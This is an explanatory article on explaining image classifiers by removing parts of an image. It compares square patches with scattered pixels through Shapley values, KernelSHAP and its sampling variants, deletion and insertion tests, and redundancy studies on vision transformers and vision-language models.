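# Explaining image classifiers by removing square patches instead of random pixels

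## How removing parts of an image explains a prediction

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes in a picture and returns a score for each label on a fixed list. Given a photograph of a small dog with a ball, it may return "pomeranian" with high probability. That result could depend on the dog's face, its fur, the ball or something in the background, and nobody can tell which from the score or from the network's millions of weights. Removal methods try to find out by covering part of the picture, running the classifier again, and recording how far the score falls.

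*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) gave the first well-known demonstration. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a picture of a dog with a ball and recorded the top label and the probability of the correct label at each position. The probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. When it covered the face but not the ball, the top label changed to "tennis ball". In a second picture, of a car, the strongest feature in a late layer of the network corresponded to the lettering on the car, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel. The part of an image that produces a strong response inside the network can therefore differ from the part that strongly affects the prediction, and covering parts of the image measures the effect on the prediction directly.

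### Terms

An *attribution map* scores each pixel or region of an image by how much it contributed to the model's output. *Removal* means replacing part of the image with other content, since most networks need a full grid of pixels. The replacement content, called the *baseline*, can be black, the mean colour, a blur, or a fill from a generative model. The *unit* is the smallest piece that a method removes or keeps as a whole. It can be a pixel, a square patch, or a *superpixel*, which is a group of adjacent pixels of similar colour found by a segmentation algorithm. A *mask* lists the units kept and removed in one altered copy of the image. The *score drop* is the model's output on the original image minus its output after a removal. The amount of computation is measured in *model runs*, where one run is a single forward pass on a single image.

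In symbols, let $D$ be the set of all $d$ units, and let $u(S)$ be the model's output when the units in $S$ keep their original content and all others show the baseline. Removing a set $R$ then gives the score drop

$$u(D) - u(D \setminus R).$$

A positive drop means that the removed region supported the label. The drop is negative when covering a region raises the score. The appendix to *Grad-CAM* (2016) builds maps by sliding a square over the image and storing the drop at every position. It suggests that regions with a negative drop may contain a competing class, such as a dog when the label in question is "cat".

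### Four choices

Many explanation methods follow this recipe. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 of them by three choices: how the method removes features, which model behaviour it examines, and how it summarises the results. A map of one prediction nearly always examines the score of one class, so that choice can stay fixed here. The argument over squares depends on two more choices, what counts as a unit and which masks a method tries. That leaves four choices to compare: the unit, the way it is removed, the masks, and the summary.

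Using patches instead of individual pixels reduces the number of parts that can be removed. A 224 by 224 image, a common input size, has 50,176 pixels but only 196 non-overlapping patches of 16 by 16 pixels.

Removing pixels means replacing them with a baseline. Setting them to zero or grey discards their content completely but adds a flat shape to the image. Blurring changes the image less, but Covert and colleagues argue that it does not fully remove anything, because the blurred region still depends on the original pixels. A large, smooth object such as a mountain remains visible after blurring.

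The next step is to choose the masks, which determine which units are removed together. Removing each of the $d$ units on its own takes $d$ model runs, plus one for the original image, while trying every combination takes $2^d$. A method can also sample masks at random between these extremes. Two widely used methods, RISE and LIME, do this and remove several regions at once.

Finally, the method turns the recorded outputs into scores. The simplest rule scores each unit by how much the output dropped when that unit was removed. Other rules average the output over all masks that kept the unit, or fit a linear model to the results. If a pixel belongs to several overlapping squares, the method also needs a rule for combining their scores.

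The sliding grey square method removes one square at a time, fills it with grey, and records the resulting probability at the square's position. These choices are largely independent. In *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) count every unused combination of removal and summary techniques as a viable new method. This matters for judging squares because two methods that remove different shapes often also differ in fill or summary, and any of these differences may explain why one produces a better map.

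### The Shapley value

Removing one unit at a time understates the importance of units that duplicate each other. Suppose a photograph of a dog has two units, the head and the body, and the probability of "dog" is 0.9 with both in view, 0.8 with the head alone, 0.7 with the body alone and 0.1 with neither. Removing the head lowers the probability by 0.2, and removing the body lowers it by 0.1. These drops add up to 0.3, but removing both parts lowers the probability by 0.8. The separate drops are small because either part alone is enough to keep the probability high. With closer duplicates, both drops approach zero, even though the prediction depends entirely on the pair.

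The *Shapley value*, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, deals with this by averaging over orders. Start from the baseline image and add the units one by one. If the head comes first it raises the probability by 0.7, from 0.1 to 0.8, and the body then adds 0.1. If the body comes first it adds 0.6, and the head then adds 0.2. The head's average is 0.45 and the body's is 0.35, and the two sum to exactly 0.8. For $d$ units the general formula is

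$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1} \bigl( u(S \cup \{i\}) - u(S) \bigr).$$

The bracket is the marginal effect of adding unit $i$ to a set $S$ that lacks it. The binomial coefficient counts the sets of the same size as $S$, so every size gets the same total weight. This is equivalent to averaging the marginal effect over all orders of the units.

The Shapley value is appealing because it is the only rule with all four of the following properties. The scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs on the full image and the baseline image. Two units that always have the same marginal effect get equal scores. A unit that never changes the output gets zero. If the output is the sum of two functions, each unit's score is the sum of its scores for those functions. Covert and colleagues regard the Shapley value as the most complete of the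 summaries they compare.

The formula requires $u(S)$ for every subset, so two units take four model runs, and each further unit doubles the count. The properties also do not specify which baseline to use. A black fill and a blurred fill give different functions $u$, and so different Shapley values for the same photograph. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, make the general point that every attribution method relies on assumptions.

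### How researchers score a map

Different methods produce different maps. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Nobody has a correct map to check them against, so researchers commonly use two kinds of substitute.

One kind of score measures whether the map highlights the object. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) introduced the pointing game in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. It counts a hit when the map's highest-scoring point falls inside the region a human annotator marked. The score is the share of hits, averaged over object categories. Other *localisation* scores measure how much the highlighted area overlaps with the marked region.

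A classifier may not be using the object to make its prediction. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a car on a road. If the road contributed to the label "car", a map that highlights the road is right about the model but scores lower on localisation. Localisation scores therefore depend on both the map and what the classifier uses, which is why *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) still treats annotations as a proxy.

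The other kind stays with the model. In the *deletion* test that Petsiuk and colleagues proposed, a program removes pixels in order, from the highest-scoring to the lowest, and plots the class probability against the fraction removed. A good map finds the important pixels early, so the curve falls fast and the area under it is small. The *insertion* test starts from an image with nothing in it and adds pixels in the same order, so a large area is good. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, write the insertion area as

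$$\text{AUC}_{\text{ins}} = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{i=1}^{d} c_i,$$

where $c_i$ compares the model's output with only the $i$ top-ranked features in place to its output on the full image. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, give a worked case of deletion: a photograph that a network confidently labels "albatross", with black as the baseline, yields a deletion area of 0.27. A curve that stayed at 1 until 27% of the pixels had gone and then fell straight to 0 would have the same area.

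The insertion and deletion tests usually have different baselines. Petsiuk and colleagues blur the starting image for insertion because an oval of real pixels on a plain canvas can make a classifier return "balloon". For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can usually compensate for a small blurred region using its surroundings and the coarse detail that remains. Møller and colleagues likewise use zeros for deletion and blur for insertion. *Saliency-R1* (2026) extends the tests beyond classifiers to a model that answers in text about images, measuring how the likelihood of its response changes after 5%, 15% and 30% of the pixels are inserted or deleted.

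One weakness of deletion and insertion is that they depend only on the ranking of the pixels, so two maps with the same order but very different scores get the same result. Another is that sorting by Shapley value may not give the best curve when features interact, as Hama and colleagues show, though it does when the model is an increasing function of a sum of separate effects.

The choice of baseline is a more serious problem. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, using a standard network, ResNet50. They found that the ranking of methods by deletion score changed markedly with the baseline, and they traced the effect to a case as simple as a linear model. Setting a feature to zero changes a linear model's output by the feature's weight times its value, so occlusion, the sliding-square approach,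 is among the methods with the best possible deletion score. Adding random noise to the feature instead changes the output in proportion to the weight alone, so plain gradient maps score best. The ranking by insertion score was steadier, but about 80% of that score came from images far from anything in the training data.

The size of the removed pieces matters too. In a 2016 test that Hama and colleagues describe as a forerunner of deletion, Samek and colleagues replaced blocks of 9 by 9 pixels with random noise. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, lists the size of the pieces among the design choices that affect such tests, along with the replacement and the class whose score the test tracks. A comparison between square removal and pixel removal is therefore hard to interpret unless it reports what pieces the test removes and what it fills them with.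 A test that replaces blocks with grey measures nearly the same thing as a method that covers blocks with grey, so that method will probably score better on it.

### The 2019 argument for squares

*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) argues for removing squares in one short paragraph. Most of the paper concerns infidelity, the expected squared difference between the score drop that an explanation predicts for a random removal and the actual drop. Removing squares is one way to choose the random removals. The paragraph replaces the random pixel subsets that lead to the Shapley value with square patches. It cites no measurement and does not separate four claims that need different evidence.

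- Scattered removal takes away little information. Removing random subsets of pixels "may be somewhat meaningless", Yeh and colleagues write, because the surrounding pixels that survive leave very little loss. This is a claim about images, and it does not settle what a given network will do. Petsiuk and colleagues had the opposite worry about masking pixels independently, namely that slight changes in pixel values can swing the score a great deal.
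- Nobody can try all the subsets. For high-dimensional images, the number of possible removals puts a complete enumeration out of reach. The claim is arithmetic, but it tells against pixel subsets only if a method needs the complete enumeration, or a sample too large to afford.
- Squares cost less. The paragraph asserts an improvement in computational complexity without giving a count. How large the saving is depends on the comparison, since exact Shapley values over pixels and a sampled estimate of them differ enormously in price.
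- Squares capture spatial relationships better. Yeh and colleagues do not define the phrase. A natural reading is that neighbouring pixels tend to belong to the same part of an object, an eye or a wheel, so that removing them together tests the part as a whole. That would favour any compact region, and they themselves add that more complex random masks, such as those of RISE, could take the square's place.

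## What a model loses when scattered pixels are removed

Yeh and colleagues object to random pixel subsets because so little is lost when the surrounding pixels survive. This could mean that the image still holds enough information for something suited to the task to fill in the gaps or name the object, or that the classifier's output hardly changes. The first is often true without the second, because a network can fail on a damaged image that another network, trained differently, classifies correctly. There is good evidence that the information survives, but the output, which is all that a removal method records, often changes a great deal anyway.

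### How well neighbours predict a missing pixel

A first-order Gaussian chain is a crude but convenient model of a row of pixels in a smooth picture. In this example, pixel values have mean 0 and variance 1, and pixels $k$ steps apart have a correlation of $0.95^k$. Once the nearest surviving pixel on each side of a removed pixel is known, pixels farther away add nothing to the prediction of its value.

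Let the nearest survivors lie $m$ steps to the left and $m$ steps to the right of a missing pixel. Each has correlation $a = 0.95^m$ with the missing pixel, and they have correlation $a^2$ with each other. The best estimate of the missing value is $\frac{a}{1+a^2}$ times the sum of the two survivors, and the variance that remains is

$$1 - \frac{2a^2}{1+a^2} = \frac{1-r}{1+r}, \qquad r = a^2 = 0.95^{2m}.$$

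For one missing pixel, $m = 1$ and $r = 0.9025$, so about 5% of the variance remains and the estimate is almost exactly the average of the two neighbours. At the centre of a 15-pixel gap, $m = 8$ and $r$ is about 0.44, so 39% of the variance remains.

A missing pixel $s$ steps from one surviving pixel and $t$ steps from the other has a remaining variance of $(1-q^s)(1-q^t)/(1-q^{s+t})$, where $q = 0.9025$. To compare scattered removal with a solid gap, we can average this variance over all the missing pixels.

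| Removed from the row | Average variance left in a removed pixel |
|---|---|
| One pixel | 5% |
| Half of all pixels, at random | 8.5% |
| 15 adjacent pixels | 28% |
| 90% of all pixels, at random | 31% |

Removing half the row at random therefore destroys much less information per pixel than cutting out one run of 15. This difference disappears at very high removal rates, where random removal also produces long gaps. In a real image, surviving pixels above and below make missing values easier to predict. But unlike a Gaussian chain, a photograph also contains details that can't be predicted from neighbouring pixels, such as a glint in an eye or a thin pen stroke.

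A classifier, though, needs the pixel values only to predict the label. *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data* (2024) studies redundancy in the information about that label. It splits images from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, into bands such as coarse and fine spatial detail, and estimates how much information each band carries about the label. Much of this information is redundant, meaning that more than one band supplies it, and little is unique to a single band. A large synergistic part is available only when bands are combined, so keeping one band and discarding the rest still loses information about the label. Each band covers the whole image, so the result does not directly show that one region can replace another.

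### Removing 90% of the pixels

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much information about the label remains after scattered pixels are removed. They mainly wanted to test attribution methods, so they deleted the pixels each method ranked highest and trained a new network on the damaged images, a procedure they called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". As a control, they also deleted pixels at random.

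The control replaced 90% of the pixels in ImageNet's training and test photographs with the mean colour. Five ResNet-50 networks trained from scratch on the altered photographs averaged 63.53% accuracy, about 13 percentage points below the 76.68% for networks trained and tested on clean images. Guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would score about 0.1%. The 63.53% is a lower bound on the accuracy that the remaining pixels support, since a better network or a longer training run might recover more.

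Hooker and colleagues also gave the damaged test images to a network trained only on clean ones, and its accuracy was 0.5%. Both networks faced the same kind of damage, so missing information cannot explain the 63-point gap between them. The cause is distribution shift. The network trained on clean photographs had never had to classify isolated dots of picture in a field of flat colour, and it had not learned, as the retrained network had, that the mean colour marks missing data.

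An artificial example in the same paper shows how this can mislead. Hooker and colleagues generated data with 16 features, only four of which were informative about the label, and added strong noise shared across the features. They fitted a linear model and then deleted features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. The model's accuracy fell quickly, as though those features had been important. The model may have been using them to estimate the shared noise and subtract it. When they refitted the model after each deletion, accuracy held until they had deleted 75% of the features and began deleting the informative ones.

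Retraining, however, provides information about the data. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one that made the original prediction. To explain why a particular classifier labeled an image "pomeranian", one has to query that classifier, despite any distribution shift caused by removing pixels.

Removing scattered pixels causes a serious problem for Shapley values over pixels. The Shapley formula gives every subset size the same total weight, so about a tenth of the weight falls on images with fewer than 10% of their pixels left. An ordinary ResNet-50 recognises almost nothing in these images, even though they may still contain enough information to identify the object. The marginal effects measured on them therefore come from a model that has already failed.

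Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Dropping Pixels for Adversarial Robustness*, found similar redundancy in smaller images. They set 90% of the colour values to zero, using a new random pattern for each image in every round of training, and tested on images damaged in the same way. Accuracy fell by about 4% on German traffic signs. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 93.9% to 81.1%, or to 83.0% when the share of dropped values varied during training. The deeper network did better on the damaged CIFAR-10 images, with 81.1% for 110 layers and 75.2% for 20.

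Hosseini and colleagues also examined the first-layer filters of the network trained at a 90% drop rate. In an ordinary image network, these small filters respond to edges and blobs, which are patterns across several adjacent pixels. In this network, the filters had large values only at their centre, so the layer mostly passed on scaled copies of the image without combining neighbouring pixels. They then trained another network to label the sparse images correctly while giving a deliberately uninformative answer on intact ones. It still reached 78.9% on the sparse images. Being able to classify sparse images therefore barely depends on being able to classify intact ones, which helps explain why a network trained only on intact images does so badly on sparse ones.

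### Why scattered pixels can change the output

Petsiuk and colleagues avoided masking pixels independently for what sounds like the opposite reason, that small pixel changes can cause large swings in the score. They reported no measurement of this, but the worry is reasonable, since researchers have long known how to fool image networks with changes too small for people to notice. Their method, RISE, instead builds its masks from coarse grids with soft edges.

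A short calculation shows that both complaints can be true of the same image. Suppose that a mask keeps each pixel independently with probability $p$ and otherwise replaces it with a baseline colour. Write $z_i$ for the difference between pixel $i$ and the baseline, and let $M_i$ be 1 if the pixel stays and 0 if it goes. The masked image is then

$$M_i z_i = p\,z_i + (M_i - p)\,z_i.$$

The term $p\,z_i$ is the whole original picture at lower contrast, which is why so much information survives. The other term is noise with mean zero and variance $p(1-p)z_i^2$ at pixel $i$, and it is uncorrelated between pixels.

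Uncorrelated noise has equal expected power at every *spatial frequency*, the rate at which brightness varies across the image. Low frequencies correspond to broad shapes and high frequencies to fine texture. Photographs have most of their power at low frequencies, so broad shapes remain visible through the noise while fine texture can be hidden. The ratio of total noise power to picture power is $(1-p)/p$, where $p$ is the fraction of pixels kept. This ratio is one ninth when 10% of pixels are removed and nine when 90% are removed.

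Removing pixels in a compact block disturbs fine detail much less than removing scattered pixels. Replacing 196 scattered pixels with grey, with no two touching, creates 784 pixel-lengths of artificial edge, compared with 56 for the same number of pixels in a 14 by 14 square.

At least some classifiers rely on high-frequency traces that people cannot see. Wang, Oramas and Tuytelaars (2021), in *Towards Human-Understandable Visual Explanations*, trained a vision transformer to tell real faces from computer-generated ones. It was 99.97% accurate, but when they smoothed away the finest texture, its accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance for two classes.

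They then removed pixels from the unsmoothed faces. Removing 20% at random again reduced accuracy to chance, while removing the 20% that the classifier's own attention map ranked highest left it near 99%. Measurements of the images' frequencies explained the difference. Removing random pixels, which were spread everywhere, destroyed the frequency pattern, while removing the top-ranked pixels, which sat in clusters, left most of it intact. Judged by score drop alone, the random pixels would have looked far more important than the top-ranked ones. This is an extreme case because the task depended on fine texture. A classifier trained on smoothed faces behaved more as one would hope, with accuracy falling almost to chance when the top-ranked 20% were removed and staying at about 75% under random removal.

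Even with that second classifier, random removal did more harm at the very start. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the transformer's input, which consists of patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Scattered pixels damage many of these patches. In a 224 by 224 image, removing 196 random pixels, less than 0.4% of the total, would affect about 124 of the 196 patches on average, while removing a 14 by 14 square, which has the same number of pixels, would affect at most four.

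Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, found the same early effect on ordinary photographs. They masked ImageNet images for VGG-16, an older convolutional network, and tracked its score for the correct class. At first the score fell faster under random masking than under masking guided by Grad-CAM, which computes its map from the network's internal responses and gradients. The gap shrank as they masked more. Methods that ranked isolated pixels highest also produced faster drops than methods that highlighted connected areas.

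To separate the effect of the pixels' location from that of their scatter, Wang and Wang selected 15,000 to 30,000 of the pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest and masked random pixels within that set. The score fell faster than under either random masking of the whole image or plain Grad-CAM masking. The difference from Grad-CAM was greatest when about half of the set was masked, and it vanished as the rest was masked and the scatter disappeared. Both location and scatter therefore contributed. Wang and Wang acknowledge that the separation is approximate, because the area, scatter and number of masked pixels cannot be varied independently.

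Brocki and Chung (2022), in *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks*, tried to bound the share of the accuracy loss that comes from such artefacts. They treated the loss as the sum of two effects, one from removing information and one from introducing artefacts. To estimate the second, they took the mask computed for one photograph, shifted it, and applied it to an unrelated photograph. The mask's ranking is unrelated to which pixels matter in the new photograph, so removing its top-ranked pixels should remove as much information as removing its bottom-ranked ones. Any difference in accuracy between the two must come from the arrangement of the removed pixels. They combined that difference with the accuracy lost by removing the least important pixels from the photograph the mask was computed for, which gave an upper bound on the effect of the artefacts.

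For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with 20% of the pixels replaced by a heavily blurred copy, the bound was small enough to rank the attribution methods. With 40% replaced, the model lost most of its accuracy under every ranking except the random one. Random scatter was the mildest treatment here, but it was initially among the harsher ones in Wang and Wang's tests, which filled the gaps with zeros or noise. The networks also differ, but the fill is a likely reason. A blurred value differs little from the surrounding pixels, so the output stays steady and shows that the information has survived.

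When scattered pixels are removed, their neighbours can still supply much of the missing information, and the removal adds artificial edges. Removing connected regions reduces both problems because it takes away more of those neighbours and creates less artificial edge per pixel removed. The two problems cause different faults in a pixel-level map. The map will be faint if the model's output barely responds to scattered removal, and strong but wrong if the output responds to the artificial edges. Filling the gaps with values that match the neighbours can fix the second fault but worsen the first, because it restores the information that was removed.

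### Redundancy between patches

Patches can also be redundant, like the dog's head and body in the earlier example. This is easy to test with vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and turn each into a vector called a *token*. An experimenter can leave tokens out without filling the gaps, which avoids the artificial edges that removing scattered pixels creates.

In *Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) cite earlier studies in which vision transformers kept their performance after losing some of their tokens at various layers. They attribute this to overlap in the tokens' visual content, which means that many tokens carry similar information.

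However, accuracy can stay high either because the dropped patches duplicate others or because they never mattered. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) gives evidence that the second reason is common. It ranks patches by how closely their features match the summary vector a transformer uses for its prediction, then masks them in the input image. The highest-ranked patches lie mostly in the background. Masking up to 70% of the patches, highest-ranked first, did not reduce a standard transformer's ImageNet accuracy, and in some cases raised it by 1.2%. Masking the lowest-ranked 70%, which contain most of the object, cut accuracy by up to 60%. A random half of the patches usually includes a good part of the object, so stable accuracy under random dropping does not show that the object's own patches are interchangeable.

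Vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, allow the same test on a wider range of tasks. In *Are We Evaluating VLM Token Pruning Right?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) dropped visual tokens at random and counted how many of a model's originally correct answers stayed correct. Qwen3-VL-8B kept an average of 86.6% of its correct answers across eight benchmarks with a fifth of its visual tokens, and 79.1% with a tenth. An older model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, kept an average of 79.9% across nine benchmarks with 64 of its 576 tokens.

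The averages combine tasks with very different results. When tokens were dropped at random, Qwen3-VL-8B needed 45 of 155 tokens to keep 95% of its correct answers on MMBench, a test of general perception and reasoning. For the same threshold, it needed 489 of 750 on TextVQA, which requires reading text in the picture, and 186 of 268 on GQA, whose questions often concern relations between several objects.

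Li and colleagues offer a simple model that helps to explain the pattern. Let an image have $M$ patches, of which any one of $N$ is enough for a correct answer, and keep $B$ patches at random. The probability of keeping at least one of the sufficient patches is

$$1 - \binom{M-N}{B} \Big/ \binom{M}{B}.$$

If 39 of 196 patches, about a fifth, are kept at random, the probability of keeping at least one that is enough for the answer is 90% when any of ten patches would do and 36% when only two would. A large animal may resemble the first case and a small sign the second. This calculation leaves out answers that need several patches together, such as a whole word or the relation between two objects, which are even more easily lost.

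A method that removes one patch at a time fails when two or more patches are each enough for the classifier to reach its answer, because covering only one leaves the answer unchanged. Enlarging the removed patch to cover them all solves the problem only if they lie next to each other.

The results for vision-language models are weaker evidence about image regions than those for classifiers, partly because some questions can be answered without the image. Li and colleagues examined questions that LLaVA-1.5 got wrong at first but right under every random pattern. The share of these that it also got right from the text alone rose from about 45% with 196 visual tokens to 76% with 16. With fewer tokens, the model apparently relied more on the wording of the question. The tokens were also dropped after an image encoder had mixed information between patches, so a remaining token may carry information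 about parts of the picture whose own tokens are gone.

Removing tokens at later layers is even less comparable to removing image regions. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Token Pruning is Worse than Random*, measured how much each visual token contributed at successive layers of the language model. At a given layer, they removed every visual token except one, recorded the probability of the correct answer, then removed that token too and took the difference. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the contributions differed clearly between tokens in the first seven layers, and the differences shrank from about the ninth. On MME, a general perception test, every contribution was close to zero by layer 16, and deleting all the visual tokens there hardly affected performance. On TextVQA, the corresponding point was around layer 24.

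By those layers, the model has probably transferred what it needs from the image into its representation of the text, so dropping visual tokens there reveals little about whether the photograph was redundant. The test that masked patches in the ImageNet images before the network processed them is the most directly relevant to covering part of a photograph.

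## Why all subsets of pixels cannot be tried

Yeh and colleagues also object that nobody can try every subset of pixels in a large image. The table gives the number of masks, $2^d$, for several ways of dividing a 224 by 224 image, and the time needed to try them all at 1,000 model runs per second.

| Units | Number of units | Possible masks | Time to run them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 by 4 grid | 16 | 65,536 | 66 seconds |
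| Superpixels | 20 | about 1 million | 17 minutes |
| 7 by 7 grid | 49 | $5.6 \times 10^{14}$ | 18,000 years |
| Patches of 16 by 16 pixels | 196 | $10^{59}$ | $3 \times 10^{48}$ years |
| Pixels | 50,176 | $3 \times 10^{15{,}104}$ | $10^{15{,}094}$ years |

There are too many subsets of pixels to try them all, but the same is true of 196 patches, and even of 49. Enumeration stops being practical at around 25 units, where trying every subset already takes nine hours.

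A Shapley value is an average, so a random sample of subsets can estimate it without covering them all. The sample size needed depends heavily on the number of units, so patches also help by reducing that number.

### Sampling orders

The simplest estimate averages each unit's marginal effect over a random sample of orders instead of all of them. The estimated scores still add up to the difference between the outputs on the full image and the baseline image.

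Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Human and Model Attention* that orders are sampled because exact values take exponential time to compute. They add that removing pixels one at a time can take several hours per image, and a single random order needs about as many runs. Faster hardware shortens this, but at 1,000 runs per second, 100 orders still take about 84 minutes with single pixels, compared with 20 seconds with patches of 16×16 pixels.

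Eighty-four minutes is slow but possible, and precision is the harder problem. If the output rises by 0.8 between the baseline and the full image, the average patch has a score of 0.0041 and the average pixel only 0.000016. After 100 orders, the standard error of a score is a tenth of the standard deviation of that patch's or pixel's effect across orders. For the standard error to be smaller than the average pixel's score, that standard deviation would have to be below 0.00016.

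### KernelSHAP's regression

With sampled orders, each run contributes to the scores of at most two units. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, uses each run to inform all the scores at once. It looks for scores whose sums best predict the outputs on masked images, by minimising

$$\sum_{0<|S|<d} w(|S|)\Bigl(u(S)-u(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2, \qquad w(s)=\frac{1}{\binom{d}{s}\,s\,(d-s)},$$

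while requiring the scores to add up to $u(D)-u(\emptyset)$. If the sum covers every subset, the solution is exactly the Shapley values.

The photograph of a dog with two units, head and body, is a small example. Relative to the baseline, the head alone adds 0.7, the body alone adds 0.6, and both together add 0.8. The two one-unit subsets have equal weight, so the regression minimises $(\phi_h-0.7)^2+(\phi_b-0.6)^2$ subject to $\phi_h+\phi_b=0.8$. The solution is 0.45 for the head and 0.35 for the body, the same values that averaging over orders gave.

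Sarpong and Commey note that, in practice, KernelSHAP samples far fewer than $2^d$ masks and fits the regression to those. Its estimates approach the exact values as the sample grows towards all $2^d$ masks. Samples are often orders of magnitude smaller than that, but *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) suggests that this convergence is still a large part of why regression methods perform well.

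A regression also needs enough data to determine its unknowns. *Shapley Values* (2025), a paper on sampling masks in pairs, shows that when the model's output is a sum of separate effects, the estimate is exact once the masks supply $d-1$ independent equations. This takes at least 195 masks for 196 patches and 50,175 for the pixels. Real classifiers need more masks because their units interact.

### Which subsets KernelSHAP draws

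KernelSHAP draws each mask with probability proportional to its weight $w$. There are $\binom{d}{s}$ masks that keep $s$ units, so the binomial coefficient cancels and the probability of drawing size $s$ is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{s(d-s)}.$$

This strongly favours very small and very large subsets. With 50,176 pixels, about 60% of draws keep or remove fewer than 1% of the pixels, and about 9% keep or remove exactly one.

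Such masks reveal little about which part of a photograph matters. When fewer than 1% of the pixels are missing, the neighbouring pixels nearly determine their values, so the network's output often barely changes. A network trained on intact photographs almost certainly fails when fewer than 1% remain, as Hooker and colleagues' network failed with ten times as many pixels left.

Yeh and colleagues prove that the Shapley value minimises infidelity when the random removals follow this same distribution, which they replace with square removal. Their complaint about uninformative removals may therefore be partly about the sizes of the subsets as well as the use of pixels.

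Other estimators draw mask sizes from different distributions. In *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, Musco and Witter (2024) call KernelSHAP's choice heuristic and propose Leverage SHAP, which instead uses leverage scores, a measure of how much a regression depends on each data point. A mask of size $s$ has leverage score $1/\binom{d}{s}$, and there are $\binom{d}{s}$ such masks, so Leverage SHAP draws every size equally often. In *Adalina*, Li, Yu and Low (2026) analyse an estimator that averages weighted outputs instead of fitting a regression. They derive the distribution that minimises the number of runs their guarantee requires. For Shapley values, this makes the probability of drawing size $s$ proportional to $1/\sqrt{s(d-s)}$.

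| Method | Probability of size $s$ is proportional to | Draws keeping or removing under 1% of 50,176 pixels | Draws keeping or removing one of 196 patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | $1/(s(d-s))$ | 60% | 17% |
| Adalina | $1/\sqrt{s(d-s)}$ | 12% | 5% |
| Leverage SHAP | constant | 2% | 1% |

Masks that remove or keep very few features are also more useful when the features are patches. Removing one patch takes out 256 adjacent pixels, which is enough to test that region. Sampling masks from a different distribution helps with individual pixels but doesn't remove the difficulty, since a tenth of Leverage SHAP's masks still keep fewer than 10% of the pixels.

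### How many runs an estimate needs

*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that KernelSHAP, Leverage SHAP and several averaging methods have the same form of error. To a first approximation, the mean squared error is a variance divided by the number of masks, so halving the typical error takes four times as many masks. The variance depends on how far the model differs from a simpler approximation, which for KernelSHAP is the additive fit. The paper proves that this description of the error is accurate once the number of masks is of order $d\log^4 d$ for KernelSHAP or $d\log^2 d$ for Leverage SHAP, but it doesn't specify the constants.

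*Adalina* does give a constant. Let $\epsilon$ be the total error, meaning the square root of the summed squared errors over all units. To keep it below $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, Li and colleagues need at most

$$\frac{4\,d\,D^*C^2}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

runs, where $C$ is the largest absolute output and $D^*$ is slightly below $\pi^2$ for Shapley values. Earlier guarantees for related estimators had either an extra factor that grew with $\log d$ or a much worse dependence on $\delta$.

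The computation required by this formula grows roughly in proportion to the number of units, so pixels need about 290 times as much as patches 16 pixels wide for the same total error. Pixels also need a smaller total error to give equally useful results, because dividing a patch into 256 pixels divides its score among them.

Suppose the output rises by 0.8, and an object covering a tenth of the image accounts for the whole rise, shared equally among the units within it. We want a typical total error of one tenth of the length of the score vector (the square root of the sum of the squared scores). *Adalina* also bounds the mean squared error by $d\,D^*\,\mathbb{E}[u^2]/m$ for $m$ runs. Subtracting 0.5 from every probability leaves the Shapley values unchanged and keeps $\mathbb{E}[u^2]$ to at most 0.25. The bound then requires about 1.3 million runs for 196 patches and 96 billion for the pixels.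 At 1,000 runs per second, the patches would take about 21 minutes and the pixels about three years.

These figures assume the largest possible spread of outputs and a plain estimator, so the real requirements may be far lower. Comparing them is more informative than either number alone. When a fixed object's score is spread over more units, the number of runs needed for a given relative accuracy grows with the square of the number of units.

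Musco and Witter's guarantee implies that a better additive fit can reduce the number of model runs needed. It limits the squared error to $\epsilon\gamma$ times the squared length of the true score vector, where $\epsilon$ is here a chosen tolerance for the regression and $\gamma$ measures what the additive fit leaves unexplained relative to what it explains. For fixed $\epsilon$ and $\gamma$, the number of runs grows only slightly faster than $d$. They also note that estimating Shapley values to a guaranteed relative error is NP-hard in general, so an efficient method that works for every model is very unlikely.

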